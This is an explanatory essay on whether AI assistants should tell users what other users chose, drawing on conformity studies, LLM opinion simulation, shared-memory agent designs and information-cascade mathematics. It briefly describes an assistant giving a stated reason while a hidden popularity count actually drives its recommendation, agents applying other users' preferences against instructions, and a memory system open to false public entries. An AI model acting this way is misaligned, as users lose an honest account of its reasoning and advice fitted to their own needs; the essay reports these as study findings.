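# Should AI assistants tell users what other users chose or believed?

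## What it means for an assistant to report other users' choices

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and gives advice in conversation. It is usually built on a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text. The company that runs an assistant may be able to record what its users decide, and the assistant could then summarize those decisions for later users who ask. Bestseller lists and review sites have long done something similar. Since at least the 1930s, psychologists have studied how people's judgements change when they learn what others think.

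Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two savings plans to take. Plan A allows withdrawals at any time, while plan B pays a higher interest rate but charges savers who withdraw within five years. The assistant can explain both plans, ask when the user will need the money and recommend one. It could also add that 700 of 1,000 earlier users took plan A. This is popularity information, a statement of how many other people chose, did or believed something. It adds nothing about interest or charges, but it may still help because some of the 700 may have noticed a point that this user missed. It may also mislead the user, because the 700 may have had other needs or copied one another.

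### Four things the assistant could report

An assistant could report facts about earlier users besides how many took plan A. All four statements below could be true of the same 1,000 people.

| Kind of report | What the assistant could add | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 700 of 1,000 took plan A | What did people do? |
| Beliefs | 450 of 1,000 thought plan A would leave them with more money | What did people think was true? |
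| Outcomes | After five years, savers in plan B had £300 more on average | What happened to the people who chose each plan? |
| Approval | 800 of 1,000 think people should put savings where they cannot easily spend them | What do people think one ought to do? |

On these figures, at least 250 people took plan A without believing it would make them richer. Perhaps they wanted access to the money in an emergency, or took whichever plan came first on the screen. A user who hears only that 700 people chose A will probably assume they all thought it was the better plan.

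A count of choices also doesn't show how sure people were. A saver who found plan A slightly better and a saver who was certain of it each add one to the total. A private signal is economists' term for evidence that one person has and others cannot see directly. Here it might be a careful reading of the small print, or a bad experience with the bank behind plan B. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys thirty years of theory on how people learn from each other. In the simplest model it presents, people who can see each other's signals almost surely end up choosing correctly, but people who see only each other's choices can settle on the wrong option and stay there. So a report of what earlier users believed, and why, can be more informative than a report of what they chose.

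Outcome information, which describes how a choice turned out for the people who made it, comes closest to what the user wants to know. But it is only available late, so nobody can yet say how a five-year plan worked out for people who joined last month. Comparing outcomes can also be misleading. The people who chose plan B could presumably leave their money alone, and a user who will need the money next spring may not gain the same extra £300.

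Approval is the easiest of the four to confuse with choice, since people mostly do what they approve of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what most of them approve or disapprove of. In one of their experiments, 139 visitors returned to their cars in a hospital garage and found a handbill on the windscreen. 11% dropped it when the floor was clean and 41% when it was littered, although hardly anyone approves of littering. Some of the visitors had just watched a stranger drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor. The gap was wider among them (6% against 54%) than among the rest (14% against 32%). This difference was statistically significant, but neither the decrease on the clean floor nor the increase on the littered floor was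 significant on its own.

The stranger changed what visitors noticed in the garage while barely changing the garage itself. Telling a user about the 700 may likewise change what the user notices. Someone who was weighing interest against access now also has a majority to consider, but isn't told about the 800 who favour locking savings away.

### Why people follow others

A user who moves towards plan A after hearing the figure may think the 700 know something about the plans, or may want to fit in and feel uneasy about being in the minority. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard called the first informational influence, in which a person accepts what others say as evidence about reality, and the second normative influence, in which a person conforms to what others expect.

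The experimenters tried to separate the two by having 101 students make 36 very easy judgements each, picking which of three lines matched a given line. The other participants either worked for the experimenters or were simulated by lights on a panel, and on 24 of the 36 judgements they all gave the same wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the others and answered aloud gave that wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons gave it 5.92 times, whereas people who judge such lines alone make hardly any errors. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, the average rose to 12.47, even with the partitions in place, and seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned a sense of obligation to the others.

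Deutsch and Gerard took the errors that students still made when anonymous as a sign of informational influence. That slightly overstates this influence, because some students did not realise that the others could not identify them, and a wish to fit in probably accounts for part of the 5.92. The experiment is still fairly directly relevant to the savings plans. A private chat is more like the partition than the face-to-face room, since none of the 700 will learn what the user picked.

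Deutsch and Gerard considered advice from a measuring or computing machine. They wrote that such a machine might well change someone's mind, but that this could "hardly be called a normative influence except in the most indirect sense". An assistant that only recommends plan A is in much the same position. Once it mentions 700 savers, it can also make the user want to resemble them, most of all if it describes them as people like the user.

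The distinction matters because only informational influence can make the user's view of the plans more accurate, and then only if the others knew something. If most savers found the charges as confusing as this user does, the number who chose a plan is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Deutsch and Gerard similarly proposed that people give less weight to others whom they believe to be equally unsure, but they had no data to test this. Normative influence improves the user's understanding of the plans only by luck, though it can still point to something the user values, since some people prefer to do as their friends do.

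Herding occurs when people's choices converge because they follow one another, for whatever reason. Besides learning and conformity, Bikhchandani and colleagues list concern for reputation and cases where an option becomes more valuable as more people take it, as plan A would if its fees fell with every new member. One form of herding is the informational cascade, in which people rationally ignore their private signals and copy those before them, so that later choices add no information. We can't tell from the figure of 700 which of these processes produced it, if any did. Seven hundred people could have made the same choice without herding if each had read the same table of charges alone.

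### How an assistant differs from a bestseller list

Bestseller lists, star ratings and assistants that report other users' choices are all aggregators, which combine many people's beliefs or choices into one output and show it to them. The assistant differs from older aggregators in its reach, privacy and tone, and in how little the user can check.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Many of them want advice. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) cites OpenAI's own data, in which practical guidance makes up 28.8% of conversations worldwide, though the share was only 14.7% in the Australian conversations the study analysed. With this many users, even a weak effect could change many decisions. If the sentence about the 700 moved 2% of users from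 plan B to plan A, it would move 20,000 of every million who asked. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, make the general point that small systematic differences in AI advice could shift behaviour across a whole population.

Everyone sees the same bestseller list, so a rival publisher or a journalist can dispute it. An assistant speaks to one person at a time, so two users could hear different figures about the same two plans and never find out. Users also can't check what the figure is based on. A star rating usually comes with dated reviews, but a sentence in a chat about how many of 1,000 users "took plan A" doesn't show who those users were, when they chose, whether they opened an account or only said they would, or whether the assistant had recommended plan A to them.

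The assistant also presents the figure as an adviser, and people often act on its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who talked for twenty minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, about matters such as health or careers, 75% later reported following its advice. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. "700 of 1,000 took it" looks like a good justification, though, because it is short and precise and sounds like evidence.

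What people do with money at stake is stronger evidence than what they report about their own conduct, and here it gives a different result. Maier and colleagues asked participants to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human one. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and the differences were not statistically significant. One likely reason is that the advisers who named a sum suggested similar amounts, on average £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an assistant that pushes everyone the same way, as a popularity figure would.

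### Volunteered, requested or silent

An assistant can use what it knows about the 700 in three ways. It can volunteer the figure, give it when the user asks, or let it shape the recommendation without mentioning it.

If the assistant volunteers the figure, even users who had already reached a sound view hear it. It then matters a good deal whether users form their own answer first. In Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous condition, students who didn't record an answer before seeing the others' made an average of 5.92 socially influenced errors. Those who first noted their answer on an erasable pad made 3.90, and those who first wrote it on paper made 1.37. An assistant that opens with the figure gives the user no chance to form an answer before hearing it.

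A user who asks for the figure has already decided that other people's choices are relevant, and can then ask who those people were. In *SoulSeek*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI search tool for the Chinese platform RedNote that let users state which kinds of authors, posts and reader reactions the search should favour. Ten people used this version and ten used one without the feature. On a five-point scale, the first group rated the trustworthiness of the results at 4.55 and their own control over the search at 4.20, compared with 3.50 and 2.60 in the second group. The groups were tiny, but the participants' comments are informative. One participant trusted written comments more than the number of likes, because comments take effort to write. Another wanted the experiences of people in a similar situation. If these users were choosing between the savings plans, they would ask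 what savers with similar needs believed and how their choices turned out, and would have limited use for a bare count.

Silent use is the hardest to notice. The operator might put the count in the text the model receives before it answers, or the count might come from a cross-user memory, which lets an assistant use experience from one user's sessions to help another. The assistant then recommends plan A and cites easy access, although the count of 700 is part of the real reason. Other people's judgements can change a model's answers. *Who Do LLMs Trust* (2026) tested how far models conform to unanimous earlier answers attributed to friends, experts or other models, and found that they conformed more to human experts than to other models.

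Users can discount a figure about other people's choices only if the assistant tells them the figure. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) had AI agents choose one item from a list, sometimes with a description of the person or a record of earlier choices, and reply with only the title. Choices made through these agents were less distinctive and less varied than people's own. The study does not attribute this to popularity counts, but a user who receives only a title cannot tell whether one influenced the choice. A provider's rule against volunteering such figures would not stop an assistant from using them to choose.

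### A question that experiments can answer

Whether an assistant should report other users' choices depends on the kind of decision, such as which phone to buy, how to save or which medical treatment to have. Researchers can test for which decisions, and in which form, the information improves the user's judgement.

A test for the savings plans might start by asking users which plan they lean towards. The assistant then gives one randomly chosen group a plain explanation of both plans, a second group the same explanation plus the 700, and a third the explanation plus the outcomes for each plan. The researchers decide in advance what counts as the right choice, for instance the plan that leaves a user with more money after charges on the date they need it. The information helps if, compared with the plain explanation, it moves more users from the wrong choice to the right one than the reverse.

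The average effect can hide harm to a minority of users. Suppose plan A is right for 70% of users. The figure of 700 then pushes most people toward the right plan and the other 30% toward the wrong one. Those 30% have unusual needs, so individual advice was worth most to them. A fair test needs separate results for the two groups.

Many decisions, such as how much to give to charity, have no right answer that a researcher could fix beforehand. For these decisions, the test needs a softer standard, such as whether the choice fits priorities the user stated at the start, or whether the user still stands by it a year later. Whether users trust the advice or follow it is a poor substitute. Shu and colleagues measured how trustworthy the results seemed to users, not whether they were correct. Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed the AI's advice but that doing so did not improve their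 well-being.

A trial of this kind would still miss one effect because it measures each user only once. If someone chooses plan A because the other 700 did, the assistant will tell the next user that 701 people chose it, though the increase reflects no new evidence about the plan.

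## What an assistant can know about its other users

An assistant can report that 700 of 1,000 earlier users chose plan A only if some system has counted them. The assistant's language model has no such count and handles each conversation separately. It can access other users' decisions only if the operator includes a record of them in its input or gives it a tool to look them up.

A model without a record of what other users chose can still write "most people choose plan A", because sentences like that are common in the text it learned from. The sentence is then a guess about savers in general, but it looks the same to the user as a report of a real count.

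An assistant could draw on five sources for statements about other people.

| Source | What goes in | What can come out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Web pages, books, forum posts | Common opinions and arguments | Reflects who writes, and stops at a cut-off date |
| The model's own guess | A question and a description of a group | An estimated share for each answer | At best about as accurate as asking a few dozen people |
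| Surveys and reviews | Answers from a sample, comments from customers | Measured shares, some outcomes | May be old, or cover the wrong people |
| Conversation logs | What users typed and what the assistant replied | Topics, questions, leanings | Seldom show what users finally did |
| Cross-user memory | Lessons from earlier sessions | Advice on how to do a task | Holds methods, not counts |

### Training text and the model's own guess

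Training text contains a lot of what people say about savings plans and much less about how many people chose each plan. A saver who was charged for an early withdrawal may complain on three forums, while a thousand satisfied savers write nothing. Some providers also train new models on users' conversations, but those models don't contain a tally of the conversations.

A model can nevertheless produce a percentage when someone asks what share of people would choose plan A. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the accuracy of such guesses as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate. If a share θₖ of the population would choose option k, one random person's answer has variance V = Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ), and a random sample of n people has an average squared error of V/n. A model with an average squared error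 of G is therefore worth r = V/G respondents. When the true split is 70 to 30, a sample of 23 people typically misses the 70% by about 10 points, and a sample of 1,000 by about 1.5.

The researchers tested sixteen models from six developers. The models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents on 961 questions from older surveys, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scoring highest. The models may have seen some of those results in training, so the researchers added 250 questions from polls that began in October or early November 2026, after every model's training had ended. The range on these new questions was 7 to 49. The scores rose because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

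Results varied widely around these averages, both between questions and between populations. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than its average of 23 on three-quarters of the questions, but the worst tenth accounted for half of its squared error. It was worth 79 respondents on a set of American survey questions and only 17 on surveys from either Africa or Latin America. Larger models may not close this gap soon. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) trained 85 models of different sizes and found that predictions of opinion improve with computing power, most reliably for populations that English web text represents well.

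Asking a second model is a poor check on the first. When Claude Fable 5.2's estimate of a share was off by more than five points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Even with the best possible weights, the combined estimate from all sixteen models was only as accurate as a survey of 25 respondents, hardly better than the best model alone. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found a similar pattern in six older models tested on 60 questions in 12 countries. All six shared 58% of the variance in their errors.

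About two thirds of that common error was also the same in every country, so it cancels out when one country is compared with another. By the same logic, a model's guess that young savers like plan A more than old savers do may be more reliable than its guess about how many savers like plan A. The benefit in Zerhoudi's data was modest, though, with an average error of 19.9 points for a single country's share and 16.6 points for the difference between two countries.

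### Which way the guesses err

The direction of the error depends on how someone asks the model. They can have it play a member of the public many times and count its answers, or ask it once for percentages. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. The study took 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the public into twenty groups by race, gender and ideology. Asking for percentages came closer to the real answers in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group.

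The role-played answers were far too uniform. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was on average 0.423 lower than that of the real answers. The estimated percentages gave a standard deviation that was slightly too high, by 0.042. An assistant that imagines typical savers one by one will therefore tend to overstate how much savers agree, while one that estimates percentages may slightly understate it.

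*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) links the uniformity to the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Models with this training tend to give the same answer every time they play a respondent, but they can describe the spread of opinion when asked. Asking for a description instead cut the error by more than half. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) similarly reports that, in three pairs of models, the versions without later training were better at playing respondents, while the versions with it were generally better at estimating shares.

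The two methods can even disagree about which answer is most popular. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) reports that this happened on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three open models. So the same assistant might favour plan A when it answers as a typical saver but rank plan B first when it lists percentages.

Letting simulated people talk to each other does not make them disagree as much as real people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed the discussions of 100 human groups with model agents, each starting from one participant's answer. In the two comparisons that corrected for differences in how people and agents took part, the agent groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups.

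Guesses can also lean towards one side of a political question. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, compared nine model set-ups from the 2024 US presidential campaign with five polls. All nine overstated how many voters had a favourable view of Kamala Harris. The median prediction was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o's was well above 80%. For Donald Trump, the errors were smaller and went in both directions. Internet access did not consistently reduce the error, even though the true figures were in published polls. These models are obsolete, but that finding still matters for assistants that search the web.

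"What most people think" can also mean either the opinion most people hold or the opinion they attribute to others. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people believed that only 43% were. The researchers asked four models to estimate the believed figure for each country. The best model was off by about 5 percentage points, and the models were less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access. Models that can predict people's mistaken beliefs might also repeat them as fact when a user asks what most people want, though the study did not test this.

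### Surveys and reviews

Surveys provide real people's answers, which the model lacks. Even a survey of a different population can help. In tests by Bang and colleagues, another population's answer to the same question was as informative as a sample of 10 respondents, and more informative than the guess of any of the five open models. A recent survey of the right population is far better. For 44 questions that a weekly American poll repeated, the earlier result predicted the later one as well as a fresh sample of 286 people would have. Models that had not seen the earlier result did only as well as samples of 18 to 86 people.

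Real answers also improve a model's guesses about questions that nobody was asked. On 246 questions from the same poll, Claude Fable 5.2's guesses were as accurate as a survey of 31 people. Adding the guesses of twelve other models raised this only to 33, but showing the model the real results for half the survey raised it to about 50 on the other half. The effect was largest for subgroups such as young voters or members of one party. The model's unaided guesses were as accurate as a survey of 27 members of the subgroup, and giving it the overall result for the question raised this to 163.

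An assistant with a real survey of savers could therefore make a fair estimate of what savers under 30 choose, even if the survey gave only the overall figure, though the estimate would still be partly a guess. Surveys also record what people say they chose, which may differ from what they did choose, and there may be no survey about these two plans.

Reviews are more likely to describe outcomes, such as an unexpected charge, but they come only from customers who chose to write them. Early reviews of a five-year plan also come from people who have just opened it, so they can judge the application form but not yet the return.

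### What conversation logs leave out

The operator's own logs come from the users the assistant would be describing, and tools such as Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, can summarise large numbers of conversations by topic. But the topic of a conversation doesn't show what the user decided, and several kinds of selection make the logs an unrepresentative record of the choices people make.

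Suppose 100,000 people open one of the two savings plans in a year, and half choose each plan. People drawn to plan A are less sure when they will need their money, so 4% of them ask the assistant first, compared with 2% of people who choose plan B. The log then contains 2,000 people who go on to choose plan A and 1,000 who go on to choose plan B. Even a perfect record of their choices would show 67% choosing plan A, compared with 50% of everyone who opened a plan.

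Most people who ask an assistant for advice never return to say what they did. Suppose 4,000 savers divide evenly between two plans, but plan A has a confusing app, so 30% of its savers come back with a question that reveals their choice, compared with 5% of plan B's. The operator then knows of 600 people who took plan A and 100 who took plan B. It could truthfully tell the next user that 86% of the users whose choice it knows took plan A. With ten times as many conversations, the figure would still be 86%, but it would look more reliable because it was based on more people.

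Real logs would be messier than this. Some people ask and then open neither plan, and others ask on behalf of a parent. If the operator treats the last preference a user expressed as a choice, it counts all of them as having chosen a plan. An assistant's users also differ from savers in general. For example, people who have an adviser at the bank may never ask a chatbot.

An assistant learns about outcomes even less often. A saver who pays a withdrawal charge in year four has little reason to reopen a conversation from year one, and a satisfied saver has even less. The operator could send a follow-up question, but only some users would answer. It could also ask to connect to users' bank accounts, which would show both the choice and the balance, but only for those who agreed.

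### Sharing experience without sharing preferences

Cross-user memory avoids part of this problem because it can pass on a method without recording how many people used it. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) presents ShareMem, a design that gives each user a separate agent, an assistant that can also take actions such as clicking through a website. The agent's memory stores preferences, which are the user's own requirements, separately from experiences, which describe how to do a task and which preferences to check along the way.

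1. After a task, a language model compares the record of it with up to five similar experiences in that user's memory, and adds, rewrites or deletes entries. Its instructions tell it to replace personal details with placeholders.
2. Only the accepted changes go on to the shared pool. There a model compares them with similar shared entries and decides separately what to change.
3. When another user brings a new task, that user's agent retrieves at most five experiences from its own memory and the shared pool combined. It starts with the closest match in setting, such as the same website.
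4. The agent looks up the preferences of the user it is serving, up to ten at a time, and can search again during the task. It has no access to anyone else's preferences.

For the savings plans, a shared experience might be "find out when the user needs the money, then check that date against the charges". The date would be kept only for the user who gave it, and the 700 would not appear. Merging similar lessons also removes the repeated entries that someone could count. In one test, the shared pool ended up with one entry, while a version that only added entries held 493.

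Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with LOCAL, a version in which each agent learns only from its own user. They used Mind2Web, which tests whether an agent picks the right element and action at each step on recorded web pages, and VitaBench 2.0, in which agents arrange deliveries, travel and other services for users whose preferences change. On VitaBench they also tested SHARE-ALL, which shares experiences and shows the agent other users' preferences, labelled as hints. The table gives the percentage of correct steps on Mind2Web and of completed tasks on VitaBench.

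| Model | Mind2Web, LOCAL | Mind2Web, ShareMem | VitaBench, LOCAL | VitaBench, SHARE-ALL | VitaBench, ShareMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.06 | 47.16 | 26.93 | 25.90 | 29.10 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.17 | 47.96 | 22.57 | 23.99 | 25.03 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 40.67 | 43.13 | 18.33 | 18.24 | 19.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.29 | 47.64 | 21.88 | 22.96 | 23.13 |

On Mind2Web, shared experience raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points. On VitaBench, SHARE-ALL, which shares users' preferences as well as their experiences, did worse than ShareMem with all four models, so adding preferences did not raise average success above that of shared experience alone. SHARE-ALL still beat LOCAL with two of the models, probably because it shares experiences.

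The researchers also looked at failed VitaBench tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences. With Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, the agent had applied somebody else's preference in 1.2% to 4.9% of these failures, even though the preferences were labeled and its instructions forbade copying them. The share is small, but this is the mistake to worry about in savings advice, where the agent might plan around another person's withdrawal date.

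Sharing helped less when the user's own agent already had experience with the website. The Mind2Web figures in the table are for agents with no such experience. When agents running on Qwen had it for about half of the tasks, the gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30, and when they had it for nearly all of them, the gain disappeared.

The quality of the examples also mattered. In another test, the researchers replaced correct human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, including failed ones. ShareMem's score fell by 5.90 points, almost to LOCAL's level. On VitaBench, the system avoided this problem by learning only from tasks that the benchmark had scored as complete successes. For savings advice, such scores would take years to obtain.

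AIM, a Microsoft system, sorts individual facts instead of separating methods from preferences. A language model labels each memory public or private, and the search index hides private memories from everyone but their owner (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, *AIM*, 2026). The labelling rules treat personal preferences and financial data as private, so the fact that someone took plan A should never reach another user. The best of five models chose the correct label 96.0% of the time on 672 synthetic interactions. AIM does not check whether public memories are true, so any user can add a false one that everyone can see.

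ShareMem fixes in advance what agents may share, and AIM applies a policy. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from Amazon that decides whether each lesson should reach one user, all users of one agent, or everybody. In tests with five synthetic users and seven agents, the system raised the task completion rate by up to 16 percentage points over agents without memory, and by up to 5 over a single memory that everyone could read.

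### What current assistants show

These three memory systems are research designs that their makers tested on benchmarks. None shows a user how many others chose an option, and the opinion studies do not document a major consumer assistant that does. It is unconfirmed whether ChatGPT, Gemini or another large assistant now shows its users what other users chose.

Counts of what other users chose are most likely to exist in shopping features, because retailers record purchases, returns and ratings, which conversation logs mostly lack. A "most popular" label in a chat could describe a shop's customers, the people who wrote reviews or the assistant's own users, or it could be the model's guess. Only the provider could say which, and whether a purchase that the customer later returned counts as a choice.

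## How much evidence a majority carries, and when cascades reduce it

Suppose the provider can vouch that, of 1,000 users who each opened one of the two savings plans, 700 opened plan A. How much this should influence the next user depends on how good those people were at choosing, how independently they chose, and whether they wanted the same things from a savings plan as this user does.

### Counting independent judgements

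The count is strongest when one plan is better for everybody and each earlier user picked it with probability q, without knowing what anyone else picked. Suppose also that the next user starts out thinking each plan equally likely to be the better one. If plan A is better, a saver chooses it with probability q. If plan B is better, a saver chooses A only by mistake, with probability 1 − q. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each choice of A therefore multiplies the odds in A's favour by q/(1 − q), and each choice of B divides them by the same number. Opposite choices cancel in pairs, which leaves only the lead:

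odds that plan A is better = (q/(1 − q))ᵏ, where k is the number who chose A minus the number who chose B.

With q = 0.6, each additional choice in plan A's lead multiplies the odds that it is better by 1.5. A lead of one gives plan A a 60% chance of being better, a lead of two gives 69%, four gives 84% and ten gives 98%. When 700 savers choose plan A and 300 choose the other plan, the lead is 400 and the odds are about 10⁷⁰ to 1.

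As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their survey, the updated belief depends only on the difference between the two numbers. In this model, 7 savers against 3 are exactly as much evidence as 502 against 498. Most users would find 70% far more persuasive than 50.2%, and they can't work out the difference if an assistant gives only the percentage.

Odds of 10⁷⁰ to 1 are absurd for a choice between savings plans. Even if each saver were right only 51% of the time, a lead of 400 would give odds of about nine million to one. The error is the assumption that the savers judged independently. If 1,000 people each had an independent 60% chance of picking the better plan, the number who picked it would fall between 570 and 630 about 95% of the time, and 700 would be very unlikely. So either these savers had a better than 60% chance of being right, or something led many of them to choose the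 same plan.

The French mathematician Condorcet relied on the same assumption in his 1785 jury theorem. If each member of a group has the same independent chance, above one half, of being right, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any one member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. When members are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 people about 98%. When each member's chance is below one half, adding people makes the majority less accurate. If members are right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a misleading advert has confused most of them, a majority vote of 101 people is right about 2% of the time.

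### Judgements that share a source

Real savers read the same comparison sites, see the same plan at the top of the screen and, increasingly, ask the same assistant, so when one is wrong, others tend to be wrong too. The effective number of judgements measures how much information this correlation removes. It is the number of independent judgements that would carry as much information as a larger set of correlated ones.

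The formula comes from comparing two averages. Give every judgement the same variance, σ², and let r be the correlation between any two savers' judgements once we fix which plan is really better. The average of n such judgements has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent ones has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.1, the 1,000 savers count as 9.9 people.

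| Correlation r | 100 users | 1,000 users | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However many users the assistant counts, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, a provider with a million users has hardly more evidence than one with a thousand, although "based on a million users" sounds far more convincing. Bang and colleagues found a similar pattern with sixteen language models, whose combined estimate was barely better than the best model's alone.

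If 1,000 savers provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones, then a 700 to 300 split is equivalent to about 7 to 3. With q = 0.6, that lead of four gives plan A odds of about 5 to 1, or a probability of 84%.

Replacing 1,000 savers with ten is an approximation, because the formula matches the variance of an average, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the choices became correlated. Suppose some financial products are easy to understand and others are misleading, so the share of savers who judge correctly varies by product. If those shares follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, with a mean of 60% and r = 0.1, the exact answer is 82%, which is close to the approximation.

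Suppose instead that each saver has a 32% chance of following one newspaper column, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise decides alone. The correlation is again 0.1. About 726 savers in 1,000 will choose the better plan if the column is right, and about 410 if it is wrong. If 700 chose plan A, it would almost certainly be the better plan. But if 590 chose plan A, that would be strong evidence for plan B, because about 590 savers would choose A if B were better and the column wrongly recommended A. No provider would know the process in such detail, so the figure of ten gives only a sense of scale.

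Estimating r is hard too, because the provider would need many past decisions for which it knows both what users chose and which option was better.

### How a cascade forms

People who share no sources can still make highly correlated choices if they watch each other. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this happens even when everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in.

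In their simplest model, people choose one after another between two options. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees every earlier choice but none of the earlier signals. Anyone who finds the evidence exactly balanced flips a coin. With the savings plans and p = 0.6, it goes like this:

1. The first saver has only a private signal and follows it. Everyone later can work out from the choice what the signal was.
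2. Suppose the first saver took plan A. If the second saver's signal also favours A, the second saver takes A. If it favours B, the two signals cancel and the second saver flips a coin.
3. If the first two savers both took A, the third takes A too, even with a signal for B. If the first two chose differently, their signals must have pointed in opposite directions, so they cancel and the third saver is in the same position as the first.
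4. After two choices of A, the fourth saver knows that the third would have taken A with either signal. The third choice is therefore no evidence at all. The fourth saver faces the same decision as the third and also takes A, and so does everyone afterwards.

The third saver's decision is close. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the model, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, show that a third saver with a contrary signal should still give the popular option a probability of (p + 1)/3, which is 53% here. The notes compare the process to deuce in tennis because it continues until one side is two ahead.

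After two savers, a cascade on the better plan has begun with probability p(p + 1)/2, or 48%. A cascade on the worse plan has begun with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 28%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the process starts again with the same chances. The probability that the eventual cascade is correct is therefore 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or in general

p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)),

which comes to about 63%. On average, fewer than three savers choose before the cascade begins, and the chance that none has begun after ten savers is below 0.1%.

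So a user who learns that nearly all of 1,000 savers in such a sequence took plan A should be about 63% confident in it, compared with 60% from a single private signal. By Bayes' rule, the crowd provides about as much evidence as 1.3 independent judgements. The table compares cascades with a vote among people who never see each other's choices.

| Accuracy of one private signal | Correct cascade, ties settled by coin flip | Correct cascade, ties settled by own signal | Majority of 101 independent people correct |
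|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 84% |
| 60% | 63% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 75% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The rule for ties matters because a second saver who always follows their own private signal reveals it to everyone else, while one who flips a coin partly hides it. The later survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues assumes that savers follow their own signal in a tie, so it gives p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or 69%, for the same signals.

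The result can also depend on the order in which people choose. If the first four savers' signals favour A, A, B and B, everyone takes plan A, but if the same signals arrive as B, B, A and A, everyone takes plan B. An assistant could therefore report opposite majorities for two groups of users with identical information.

A cascade that rests on so little evidence is also easy to overturn. Suppose everyone is taking plan A, and then a public report that is right 60% of the time favours plan B. Confidence in A drops from 63% to 53%, and savers whose own signals favour B start choosing B again. An assistant that tells users one relevant fact about the withdrawal charges may therefore give them as much evidence as the unanimous choice of a thousand people.

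A cascade of this kind would produce near-unanimity, so it cannot by itself explain a split of 700 to 300. But a provider's total can mix copied and independent choices. Suppose 600 savers chose without seeing what others did and split evenly, while the other 400 watched each other and cascaded onto plan A. The total is again 700 to 300, even though the savers who chose independently favored neither plan overall.

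### When learning recovers

The result depends on people having only two options and on nobody having very strong evidence. A saver who divides £10,000 between the plans reveals more than one who must pick a single plan, because a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split show different degrees of confidence. According to the survey, later people eventually learn the truth if every small change in belief changes what a person does. This no longer holds if many beliefs lead to the same action. If plan B accepted at most three-quarters of anyone's savings, everyone who wanted to put in more would put in the same amount, and a cascade could start there.

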